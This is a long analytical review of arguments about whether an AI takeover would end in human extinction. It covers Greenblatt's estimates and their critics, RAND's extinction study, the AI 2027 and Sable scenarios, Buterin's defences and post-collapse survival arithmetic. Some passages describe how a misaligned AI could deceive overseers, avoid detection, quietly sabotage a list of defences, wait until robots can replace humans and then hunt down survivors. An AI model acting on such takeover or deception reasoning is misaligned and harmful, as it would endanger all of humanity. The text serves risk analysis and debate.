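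So far, sparing people has been a small expense. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that an AI with no concern for people might keep them because they are profitable. In Thompson's model, the AI wants zinc, which humans produce. If they can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival, it can seize everything at once or tax them. Seizing brings the AI a large amount, S, in the first period and a much smaller amount, s, in every later one, because people who have lost everything have little reason to work. Taxing brings a moderate amount, T, in every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how much the AI values the next period compared with this one. Taxing is the better choice when

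δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With invented values of 100 for S, 10 for s and 60 for T, the AI taxes if δ is at least 40/90, or about 0.44. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. The worst outcome would require no sanctions, no escape and a short-sighted AI together. Even an AI with one chance to steal might end up paying people in advance, since they could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on.

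This result depends on human output being valuable to the AI. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that an AI better than humans at everything would still leave zinc mining to them while it designed starships. But comparative advantage does not ensure that people produce enough to pay for the land and energy they use, and it did not protect working horses when machines replaced them. Suppose the AI replaced the miners with machines and received 80 in each later period instead of 10. Seizing would then yield more than taxing in every period, so even a patient AI would have no reason not to seize. Thompson's result therefore applies only while the AI still needs human labour, which may be just the early part of its rule.

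Thompson also warns that training AIs to be short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make them more predatory. This is compatible with Greenblatt's view that impatient AIs are less likely to seize power, since such training might make takeovers rarer but deadlier.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, is more optimistic still. It draws on biology, where species with conflicting aims often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. People protect bees for pollination, swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater power would make it easier for an AI to destroy other species, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them, so the author sees no reason to expect destruction more often than in nature.

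The essay concedes that indifference can kill, as human indifference has killed many rainforest species. The rainforest comparison seems to fit an AI in control better than the plankton one. Humans mostly ignore plankton because they do not want to build where plankton live, whereas an AI would begin its industrial expansion on land that people are using.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%, and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. Extinction here means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. Death includes changing people so thoroughly, without their informed consent, that they are effectively someone else. It does not include uploading (copying a mind into a computer) if the person agrees. Greenblatt would therefore not call it extinction if everyone agreed to be uploaded,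 even though no living *Homo sapiens* would remain.

Greenblatt first estimates the risk from industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and 20% likely that such a motive would fail for reasons such as impatience or racing. This gives roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that people are spared. Perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, enough to devote more than a thousandth of all resources to keeping people alive, lowers the chance of failure to about 15%. Some AIs also might not want rapid expansion. After these adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

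| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die |
| A motive to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry has not killed everyone | An average of 25% of people, on the same condition |
| All causes | About 25% | An average of about 50% of people |

The 4% covers the case where an AI actively wants to do something that would kill people, perhaps because humans featured heavily in its training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely because an AI would, on reflection, probably care about something less specific than the people who happen to be alive.

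The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 23% if the last 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which industry has not already killed everyone. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50%. This figure averages outcomes that range from almost nobody dying to everybody dying, so it is not a forecast that half of humanity would survive.

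Greenblatt calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and says he ran out of time to discuss in detail why an AI might care. The post therefore gives little argument for the 85% figure, although most of the result depends on it. When the forum LessWrong featured the post, Greenblatt regretted that there was no better one.

Greenblatt's estimates have also changed over time. In the earlier thread under Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that the AI would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. A later edit cut the chance of more than 99% dying to 20%. Since publishing the notes, Greenblatt has become somewhat less optimistic, and now puts the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at about 35% and the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about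 25%. If that 25% covers only industrial expansion, for which the notes gave 15%, the total for all causes rises to about a third. These changes came from further thought about the same arguments, not from new observations.

### Replies from the critics

One reader of Redwood Research's post accepts its reasoning about the resources needed to keep humans alive, but puts no more than 10–15% on an AI caring even a little about doing so. The reader gives about 1% to kindness learned in training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5–10% to trade with aliens. On this view, developers who could give an AI real concern for people would probably also have prevented a takeover, so if one has happened, the training probably failed to instil that concern.

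Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with this reader's figure, and changing nothing else, raises the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from about 25% to nearly 90%, so this one number accounts for almost all of their disagreement.

Greenblatt expects that AIs will fairly often care slightly about people, even without successful alignment, as a side effect of ordinary commercial training. One commenter objected that humans are the only known example of minds that respect others' wishes, and that minds with a different origin may not share the trait.

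Other critics ask what "caring slightly" means. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. The reader with the 10–15% estimate had imagined an AI that loses one point for each human death and gains 1,000 for each star it can use. This AI would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, but 100 trillion by losing a galaxy to delay, so it would let everyone die even though it cares about them.

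Greenblatt means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a certain fraction of its resources however rich it became. He says most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another commenter attributes this to human insensitivity to large numbers and sees no reason for a superintelligence to share it. The argument that sparing humans would take only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources assumes that the AI would think in fractions, which the small size of the fraction does not establish. The AI may also care about other animals. If it valued whales and chimpanzees as highly as people, it would have to give up much more to spare everyone it cared about.

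In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI has a small preference for "free people getting what they want" among millions of others. They argue that the other preferences would distort this one, much as people who love nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes.

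These scenarios are illustrations rather than predictions, and most of them leave people alive. They give much more support to the claim that an AI's slight concern for people would not give humanity a good future than to the claim that everyone would die.

Another critic of Greenblatt expects either few people or almost everyone to die. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to kill the survivors. Hospitals, armies and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, after which the toll can rise sharply. The critic compares this to airline accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

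Without assuming a takeover, this critic estimates a 29% chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like captivity. The critic also gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The critic says these estimates imply expected deaths of about 89% of people given a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. The 89% figure follows if takeovers include only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die. That would exclude a nearly bloodless takeover, which is one of the outcomes Greenblatt thinks likely. The 29% is also not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25%, because the critic groups captivity with extinction, while Greenblatt counts a captive remnant as survival.

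### Alive in captivity

Soares and his opponents disagree less about whether an AI would keep humans alive than the title of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. Soares told Christiano that he was not confidently ruling out "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer or an alien zoo". His post was about an AI with no concern for people, and he said the difference between a zoo and oblivion mattered little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe.

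Captives might even be numerous and rich, since Greenblatt thinks that giving the survivors an entire star would eventually take almost none of the AI's resources. They would still be permanently disempowered if they could never regain control of their future. If value grows roughly in line with resources, a future confined to a billionth of the available resources would probably meet Greaves's expected-value test for an existential catastrophe by an enormous margin.

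Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that humans kept by a benevolent AI would not be free. Sparrow starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." On the "republican" account of freedom, which Sparrow takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A kind owner's pet has the run of the house only until the owner changes its mind, and people in that position would spend their lives trying not to give offence. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests or if they could resist it.

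This objection would apply even to a superintelligence that worked exactly as its makers hoped. Sparrow accepts this and concludes that there is strong reason not to build one. The Effective Altruism Forum essay takes the opposite view of domestication, noting that pet Bengal cats no longer have to hunt for food and that it would be odd to call this a catastrophe. But cats, unlike humans, had no civilisation to lose. Humans kept by an AI might live well for a very long time, but they would have no way to correct it if its idea of a good life for them turned out to be wrong.

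Greenblatt thinks that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% should hardly affect what anyone does now, because a takeover is terrible either way. That is reasonable advice for people trying to prevent one. A commenter on Soares's post replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that they deserve an accurate answer. The answer also affects preparations for survival. Once an AI had complete control, it would decide how many humans survived, whatever people had stored or built. Preparations are more likely to save lives during earlier, failed takeover attempts, which Greenblatt expects could kill many people before any AI succeeds.

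## Scenario studies of how AI could kill everyone

Several groups have tried to find out whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do so, by writing out step by step how it might happen. The most sceptical of these studies comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe.

### RAND's search for a scenario

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025) tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. Michael Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team counted only the death of every person as extinction, not the collapse of society. They asked only whether an AI that tried to kill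 everyone could succeed, and did not consider its motives.

They examined three threats that people often regard as existential. Their verdicts, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, were mixed:

- Nuclear war: they found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, it could not hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and they judged that a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors too.
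- Pathogens: they could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out.
- Geoengineering, meaning the deliberate overheating of the planet until people had nowhere left to live: they called this "a true extinction threat" that might refute their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would add to it.

RAND's hypothesis is that no such scenario exists, so a single convincing one would refute it, but no number of failed ones could prove it. The hypothesis therefore has less support than the study's sceptical reputation suggests. RAND was firmer about intent, concluding that none of the three threats would plausibly kill everyone unless somebody was trying to.

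### The people an attack would miss

Vermeer begins his case for survival by noting that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Reducing the population from 8 billion to 4,000 would take a death rate of 99.99995%.

This assumes that the disease reaches everyone. An attack that killed every person it reached but missed one in a thousand would leave 8 million survivors. Some people already spend months at a time out of contact, and many others would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. Vermeer regards the difficulty of reaching everyone as the key limitation of using a pathogen to cause extinction.

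An AI would therefore have to act again, after society had collapsed, against the people its first attack had missed. For anyone interested in survival, this is RAND's most important finding. The survivors would be the hardest people to reach, and they would have had a warning. The AI might also be much weaker, because the power stations and data centres it ran on would almost certainly shut down once enough of their staff had died.

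The RAND team qualified this in two ways. An attacker could combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill nearly everyone. A much smaller population without a working society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity might die out later even if the AI never found the last survivors.

According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

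- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer expects an AI that lacked any one of the four requirements to fail, but finds it plausible that somebody could build an AI that meets them all, perhaps by accident. The requirements are not independent, since the same general competence could provide the last three.

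### An AI with no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objected that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone they conquer. By its figures, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. RAND's hypothetical disease kills 99.99%. If an AI could take control with as few deaths as in the Dutch case, it could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

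Finding the remaining survivors is much easier for an AI that stays in power. The survivors in RAND's scenarios are fairly safe because the attack ends, but an AI in control could keep looking. Suppose it had a 5% chance of finding a particular hidden group each year (an invented figure). The group would have a 36% chance of staying hidden for 20 years and a 0.6% chance of staying hidden for a century.

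One commenter objected that the reply changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied techniques that could kill everyone, and winning control would not make nuclear weapons any better at that. The commenter also asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The answer in the thread was that whoever rules a population can order one part of it to kill another, as happened in past genocides, and that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

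Genocides have usually left survivors, often because some people escaped the killers' reach. If an AI held power everywhere, people would have nowhere to escape to, so the Observatory seems right that control makes extinction much easier. Rotterdam is weaker evidence, because the Dutch could surrender expecting most of them to live, while people who knew that surrender meant death would have every reason to keep fighting. An AI planning extinction would therefore have to hide the plan or wait until resistance was hopeless.

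Unlimited time also gives the AI no particular reason to start killing people. If it could kill everyone whenever it liked, the outcome would depend on its reasons for killing or sparing people, which RAND deliberately left out. RAND's arithmetic is useful for the period before an AI has won, and the Observatory's objection applies mainly afterwards.

The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that humans had thought of. The objection is fair, but it makes the Observatory's position hard to test, because the Observatory can always answer a critic who asks for a better method by saying that the AI would find one.

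### Robots and maintainers in 2026

RAND's team thought that an AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots to do its physical work. The Observatory replied that such robots may not be far off, and that an AI could meanwhile hire people with stolen money. Hired helpers might be enough to launch an attack, but they would be of little use afterwards, when money had lost its value and the AI was hunting the survivors.

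By then the AI would need something close to what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls "self-sufficient AI". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems with their own mines, factories and chip plants, operated by robots, that can keep growing in number without human labour. If a plague killed every human one day, these systems could repair whatever broke and keep their power plants running.

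No AI in 2026 could kill everyone and then keep itself running. People still dig the ore, make the chips and staff the power stations. Public assessments have mostly dealt with whether AI could escape human control, which would be easier than surviving without people. Axios reported in September that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had judged existing systems incapable of causing a loss of control. Before it could do so, AI would have to become much better at carrying out long plans on its own, hiding what it does from its overseers, getting into systems that act on the physical world and stopping people from switching it off. Even an AI that could do all of this might lose power soon after the people who ran the grid had died.

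RAND's requirement for deception protects people less than it may seem to. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed that AI systems can scheme, and Axios mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. So far, the requirement for maintainers provides more protection, although Cotra's definition requires more than an AI would need to hunt down a few isolated groups. An AI with enough spare parts and solar panels might run for several years without being able to replace its own chips.

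An AI's need for human maintainers also protects people only until robots can replace them, and the AI could wait for humans to build those robots before trying to kill everyone.

### The last survivors in two stories

The two best-known extinction stories both give the AI time to do this. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI company called OpenBrain whose systems secretly pursue their own aims. In one of its two endings, called "race", OpenBrain and the US government press on to stay ahead of China. The other story, about an AI called Sable, is the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. SuperSummary summarises the book chapter by chapter.

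In the "race" ending, OpenBrain's AI designs factories and uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct the people building them. By the end of 2028, the factories are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs then agree to be replaced by a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve their people. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before turning on humanity, because it is more certain to succeed as it gains power. In mid-2030, it kills most people within hours in a biological attack because they have become too much of an obstacle to its factories.

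Sable has less time, because a rival laboratory might build a competing AI, and it still depends on human workers. It engineers a disease that lets it choose whom to save. People use every available AI chip to run Sable because they need it to design treatments. Robots replace the workers who die. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. About three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to improve itself without changing its aims, becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people.

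| | *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| What people do near the end | Mostly live on a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of a job | Help robots run the infrastructure |
| Last survivors | A few people in places such as bunkers and submarines | A dwindling population |
| What kills them | Drones | Probably a deliberate act, otherwise the side effects of the AI's industry |
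| Does the AI have to find them? | Yes | Not if it makes the planet uninhabitable |
| What is left | Brain scans, genomes and bioengineered human-like creatures | Machinery made from the Earth and other planets |

*AI 2027* deals with RAND's follow-up problem in half a sentence. The brevity is defensible, because by that point Consensus-1 has a vast robot economy and no organised opponent, and survivors in a few bunkers would not delay it for long. Its harder task came earlier, when it had to persuade governments to let the factories spread, so a weak point in the scenario is more likely to be there than in the ending.

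In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the AI does not need to hunt down survivors. It lets the oceans boil to cool its reactors, and if anyone lived through that, its solar collectors would cover the cropland or block out the Sun. The isolated communities that RAND describes, by contrast, survive because the world around them stays habitable. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario also conflicts with RAND's view that extinction requires an intention to cause it, although RAND based that view on three particular methods and did not consider an AI rebuilding the whole planet.

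*AI 2027* ends with creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" and spend their days in office-like surroundings approving of whatever the AI does. No *Homo sapiens* is alive, so this is human extinction in the strict sense. However, the AI has kept scans of human brains for study or revival, so it might be able to reverse the extinction.

### Whether people could defend themselves

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the story's rapid progress for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

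Buterin guesses that better air in buildings could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. He doesn't expect these measures to give humanity a clean victory over an AI that designed new diseases. But if an attack were likely to fail even partly, an AI already in a powerful position might not risk it.

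Buterin's defences would work only if the leading AI did not control local security forces everywhere, could not disable their systems at once by hacking, and could not talk people out of defending themselves. He thinks all three conditions are achievable if people prepare.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, conceded part of this in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects real events to be much less clean than the story, which his team had kept short and simple, and can imagine "a messy war" instead of a single decisive strike. He still expects humanity to lose. In the story, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal and the best AIs are all on the same side, so people would be asking their enemy to build their defences. He also fears that even a loyal AI would lose if it were six months behind.

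Another commenter, Tom Davidson, replied that six months matters little when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. He also suggested catching an AI that was holding back by asking it and human experts separately for the 50 most promising defences, then checking what the AI left out. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicious employees could convince their colleagues, because a sabotaged list would look much like an honest difference of opinion.

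The dispute depends mainly on whether people would have a capable AI on their side. If they did, Buterin's defences could save a great many lives. Even if they did not, a messy war would probably leave more survivors than the strike in *AI 2027*, and an AI damaged in the fighting would have more trouble pursuing them.

### Losing the means to live

People could also die out by gradually losing the land, income and political power they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues describe the first part of such a process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over more of this work, the pressure to look after people weakens, and when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to defend their influence in others.

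Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes a co-author of that work, who thinks it may be "more likely than not" that humanity will lose all power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually. Losing power does not in itself kill anyone, so the gradual route needs a further step to end in extinction.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible killings of "all or almost all humans" by who intended them: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. In the scenario that nobody intends, robots gain legal rights and take over most jobs, and people become a small minority of both consumers and voters. Landowners in more and more regions find that solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pay better than crops. Food runs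 short, pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up, and the machines kill people who resist violently. Most other people starve within a few years of the world giving up farming.

Nobody in this scenario intends to exterminate humanity, so the scenario does not depend on the first of RAND's four requirements. The follow-up problem is also easier, because an expanding machine economy could eventually take isolated farmers' land without anyone having to search for them.

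The last part of the story is the weakest, because growing crops would have to become impossible for nearly everyone, including subsistence farmers on land that is of little use to machines. People would have years to see this coming, although by then they might have no political means of stopping it. The story ends with "most" of the remaining humans dead. Critch and Tsimerman's stories about war between automated armies and about a robotics company at war with governments also end with most or almost all people dead. That fits their definition, but if "almost all" meant 99.9%, 8 million people would still be alive. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because nobody would be killed, though it may be the slow route that requires the least violence.

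The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risks from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which weaken societies until a shock they could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse. Extinction would again need a separate cause, but survivors of such a collapse would have fewer reserves to recover with because their societies had already been weakened.

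### What a story can prove

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios because people who hear that AI might cause extinction often ask "But how?" A scenario in which each step is possible and follows from the one before describes a possible path to extinction, and one such path is enough to refute the claim that none exists.

A scenario does not establish how probable its path is, and adding detail makes it more vivid but less likely. Ten steps that each had an 80% chance of following from the last would have an 11% chance of all happening. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is improbable in this sense. In the book's *Resources for Part II*, they write that it "isn't a prediction" and warn against getting too fixated on one narrative. In the book's online questions and answers, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version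 of events, but call the ending their "actual best guess".

They defend this combination by comparing it to chess. Someone playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, cannot predict its moves but can safely predict the result. Finding a flaw in one route to extinction would not help much if there were a hundred others. This is a good reply to critics who attack only the details, but it assumes that humanity's advantages would give little protection against a superintelligence. RAND examined two of those advantages, how scattered people are and how much AI depends on them, and found that they give considerable protection against near-future AI.

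Critics have complained that the stories stand in for evidence. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on parables and analogies, with one of its three parts devoted entirely to Sable. The psychologist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his expected dates back. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people. But they compare predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than themselves to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They say their uncertainty grows as the story goes on, which makes them least certain about the deaths at the very end.

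Writing a scenario can still expose gaps in an argument. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of a few pages, running to about 2035, in which humanity's defences hold. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck explaining who would build those defences, and when, without the hostile AIs interfering. Similarly, RAND's work implies that anyone who predicts extinction should explain how the AI would kill the last few thousand people after the first 8 billion, and what would keep its machines running in the meantime.

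## Estimates of whether the survivors of a collapse would die out

Even if a catastrophe ended after killing almost everyone, the survivors would have no power grid, food deliveries or government, and they might die out within a few decades. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, a long interview, Wiblin and Harris (2021) say that Rodriguez, whose 2020 study defined collapse as the failure of nearly all critical systems, may have spent more time on this possibility than anyone else.

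Rodriguez asked whether each of three hypothetical catastrophes, if it happened, would lead to human extinction within about a generation. None of them involves AI, so her estimates apply most directly to an AI disaster that ends, such as a failed takeover or a plague that people made with an AI's help.

### Three catastrophes

Rodriguez gives her judgements in words. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, lists the probabilities she attached to them.

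| Case | Example | Survivors at first | Her judgement on extinction | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 50% dead, infrastructure and climate intact | A pandemic | 4 billion | "Exceedingly unlikely" | Below 0.01% |
| 2: 90% dead, infrastructure damage, severe cooling | A nuclear war | 800 million | "Very unlikely" | 1–10% |
| 3: 99.99% dead, infrastructure damage, severe cooling | A war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | "Fairly unlikely" | 10–30% |

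In Case 1, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, since 4 billion people would still have working roads, farms and power stations, but she assumes a collapse as a baseline. The survivors fight over food and water until 10–100 million remain. When the leftover supplies run out, up to 10 million people could live by hunting and gathering, or hundreds of millions by farming without modern industry. One reason she is confident that survivors could feed themselves is that 1–2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million people could still feed themselves.

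One commenter on the study thought she conceded too much even here, because with half the population dead, each survivor would have twice as much stored food, good farmland and easily reached oil. Another replied that in a pandemic on course to kill half of humanity, many workers would stay at home, and soldiers could not feasibly replace them. I think the second commenter has the stronger argument, but only for the first months, because the frightened workers whom power stations need could return later.

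In Case 2, soot from a nuclear war cools the Earth for up to ten years. Most of the Northern Hemisphere could not grow food by ordinary methods, but parts of the south probably could. Rodriguez expects famine and fighting to kill hundreds of millions more people and to leave between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of survivors. She cites David Denkenberger, the director of ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after catastrophes, as one of several experts who do not expect humanity to fall below a viable number. A reply beneath the study, evidently from Denkenberger, adds that extinction still has "a non-negligible probability". Another commenter thought even a 1% chance was too high, because 800 million was roughly the world's population in 1750 and farmers now have far better crops.

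Fallout would add to the deaths. Rodriguez starts from a 1983 study, which estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout on about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. The American and Russian arsenals held about 2,500 megatons when she wrote, so by simple scaling they would contaminate up to 7.5% of the hemisphere. Billions of people could live in that area, but most of the world's land would escape lethal contamination.

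In Case 3, food stores would be enormous relative to the 800,000 survivors, and the danger would come from their small numbers. Rodriguez expects droughts, disease and other natural shocks to cut the population to tens of thousands over the following decades. She still thinks extinction is fairly unlikely, because each shock would probably miss some groups.

One sentence near the end of Case 3 instead calls extinction "fairly likely, though far from guaranteed". This is almost certainly a slip, as a commenter pointed out. Her summary and the last line of the case both use "fairly unlikely". She also writes that the extra obstacles in Case 3 raise her estimate by only 10–20% over Case 2, and adding that to the 1–10% for Case 2 gives roughly the range in the table.

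### The grace period

At first, the survivors could live on what the dead had left behind. Rodriguez calls this the "grace period", a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. People could eat food from shops and grain stores, siphon petrol, and use the tools, medicines and books. They would need this time to learn to farm and fish, since even trained explorers have starved in places where local people lived well.

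The fewer people survive, the longer the supplies last. If the world's stores could feed 8 billion people for three months (an illustrative figure), they could feed 4 billion for six months, 800 million for two and a half years and 800,000 for 2,500 years. Most of the food would spoil long before then, so Rodriguez expects it to last the Case 3 survivors somewhat more than a decade. In the other two cases, she expects a grace period of about one to ten years. For Case 2, she assumes the war destroys 55% of supplies, because about 55% of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to a nuclear alliance.

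She calls the sources for these calculations "particularly poor". A year later, in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she gave a much shorter figure for Case 1. She said that supplies shared equally among 4 billion people would last only days, and grain a week or two, rather than the several months to a year she had estimated in the study. The new figure is hard to reconcile with her remark in the same answer that many countries hold about six months of grain. She still expected the food to last for years if 99% of people died.

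Commenters on the study found it too optimistic in some ways and too pessimistic in others. Grain stocks just before the northern harvest are only about half their year-end level, and petrol may go bad in three to six months, rather than the five years Rodriguez assumed. But she also left out farm animals, including about a billion cattle, which could feed a great many people for a while.

A more difficult objection is that leftover supplies might harm the survivors. One commenter compared the survivors' economy to parts of the former Soviet Union, where owners could make more by selling a factory for scrap than by running it. People don't learn to farm by scavenging, and those with enough guns to hold a warehouse benefit most from it. In the interview, Rodriguez considers a version of this in which people fight for so long that they eat the food they needed while learning to grow more. She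 finds it hard to believe that every group in the world would make the same mistake.

### Why many separate groups are hard to wipe out

Any of these estimates might be wrong, so Rodriguez also works out how pessimistic somebody would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose the survivors live in *n* groups, and each group has a chance *p* of dying out regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that all of them die out is then

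p^n

Suppose each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, the chance of extinction is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000, it is 0.99^80, or 45%.

Small groups seem safer here only because *p* stays at 99% as the groups grow. A group of 10,000 might consist of ten villages of 1,000 people. If each village had an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all ten died out would be 0.99^10, or about 90%, and the chance of extinction would again be 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez's own estimate of the chance that a group dies out is at most 90% for a group of 10,000 and at most 80% for a group of 100,000. At 80%, the chance that all eight groups of 100,000 die out is 17%.

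Rodriguez's best guess, before allowing for damaged infrastructure or a colder climate, is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She does not derive this range from the formula. By that formula, if people lived in groups of 1,000, even odds of extinction would require each group to have a 99.1% chance of dying out if there were 80 groups, or a 92% chance if there were eight.

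The turning point seems to conflict with Case 3, in which she expects natural shocks to reduce the survivors to tens of thousands. The two may be consistent, because people who had already survived for decades would know how to feed themselves, whereas most of the 50,000 people left just after a catastrophe would not.

### A cause that reaches every group

The formula depends on the groups' fates being independent. Now suppose there is also a chance *c* that one cause kills every group. The groups take their separate chances only in the remaining 1 − *c* of cases, so the probability of extinction becomes

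c + (1 − c)p^n

The result never falls below *c*, however many groups there are. The table again uses 800,000 survivors and a 99% chance that each group dies out.

| Groups | Chance of extinction if *c* = 0 | Chance of extinction if *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% | 93% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% | 48% |
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 8,000 groups of 100 | Practically zero | 5.00% |

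Rodriguez warns that her calculations are too optimistic if the fates of the surviving groups are correlated. She suggests that a nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, and that survivors everywhere might be too shocked and distrustful to cooperate. If the groups' fates share a common cause, having 800 groups instead of 80 still helps a great deal, but having 8,000 instead of 800 hardly helps.

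An error in *p* has a similar effect, because it would apply to every group at once. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 99.9% or 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but the chance that 800 groups all die out is now about 22% instead of 0.03%. Nearly all of that 22% comes from the 99.9% case, in which life after a collapse is slightly harder than expected everywhere. This seems a more serious problem for the calculation than any particular disaster, since nobody knows *p* to within a percentage point.

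For ordinary disasters, *c* should still be small. Droughts and floods are regional. Natural disasters killed about 3.5 million people in 1931, the deadliest year for them in the past century, but that was just under 0.2% of humanity. Diseases would spread less because they need carriers, and survivors without fuel or aircraft would travel much less. Even a nuclear winter would be milder in some places than in others, and it would end. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin makes the same point by asking how everyone in South America and Africa would also have died.

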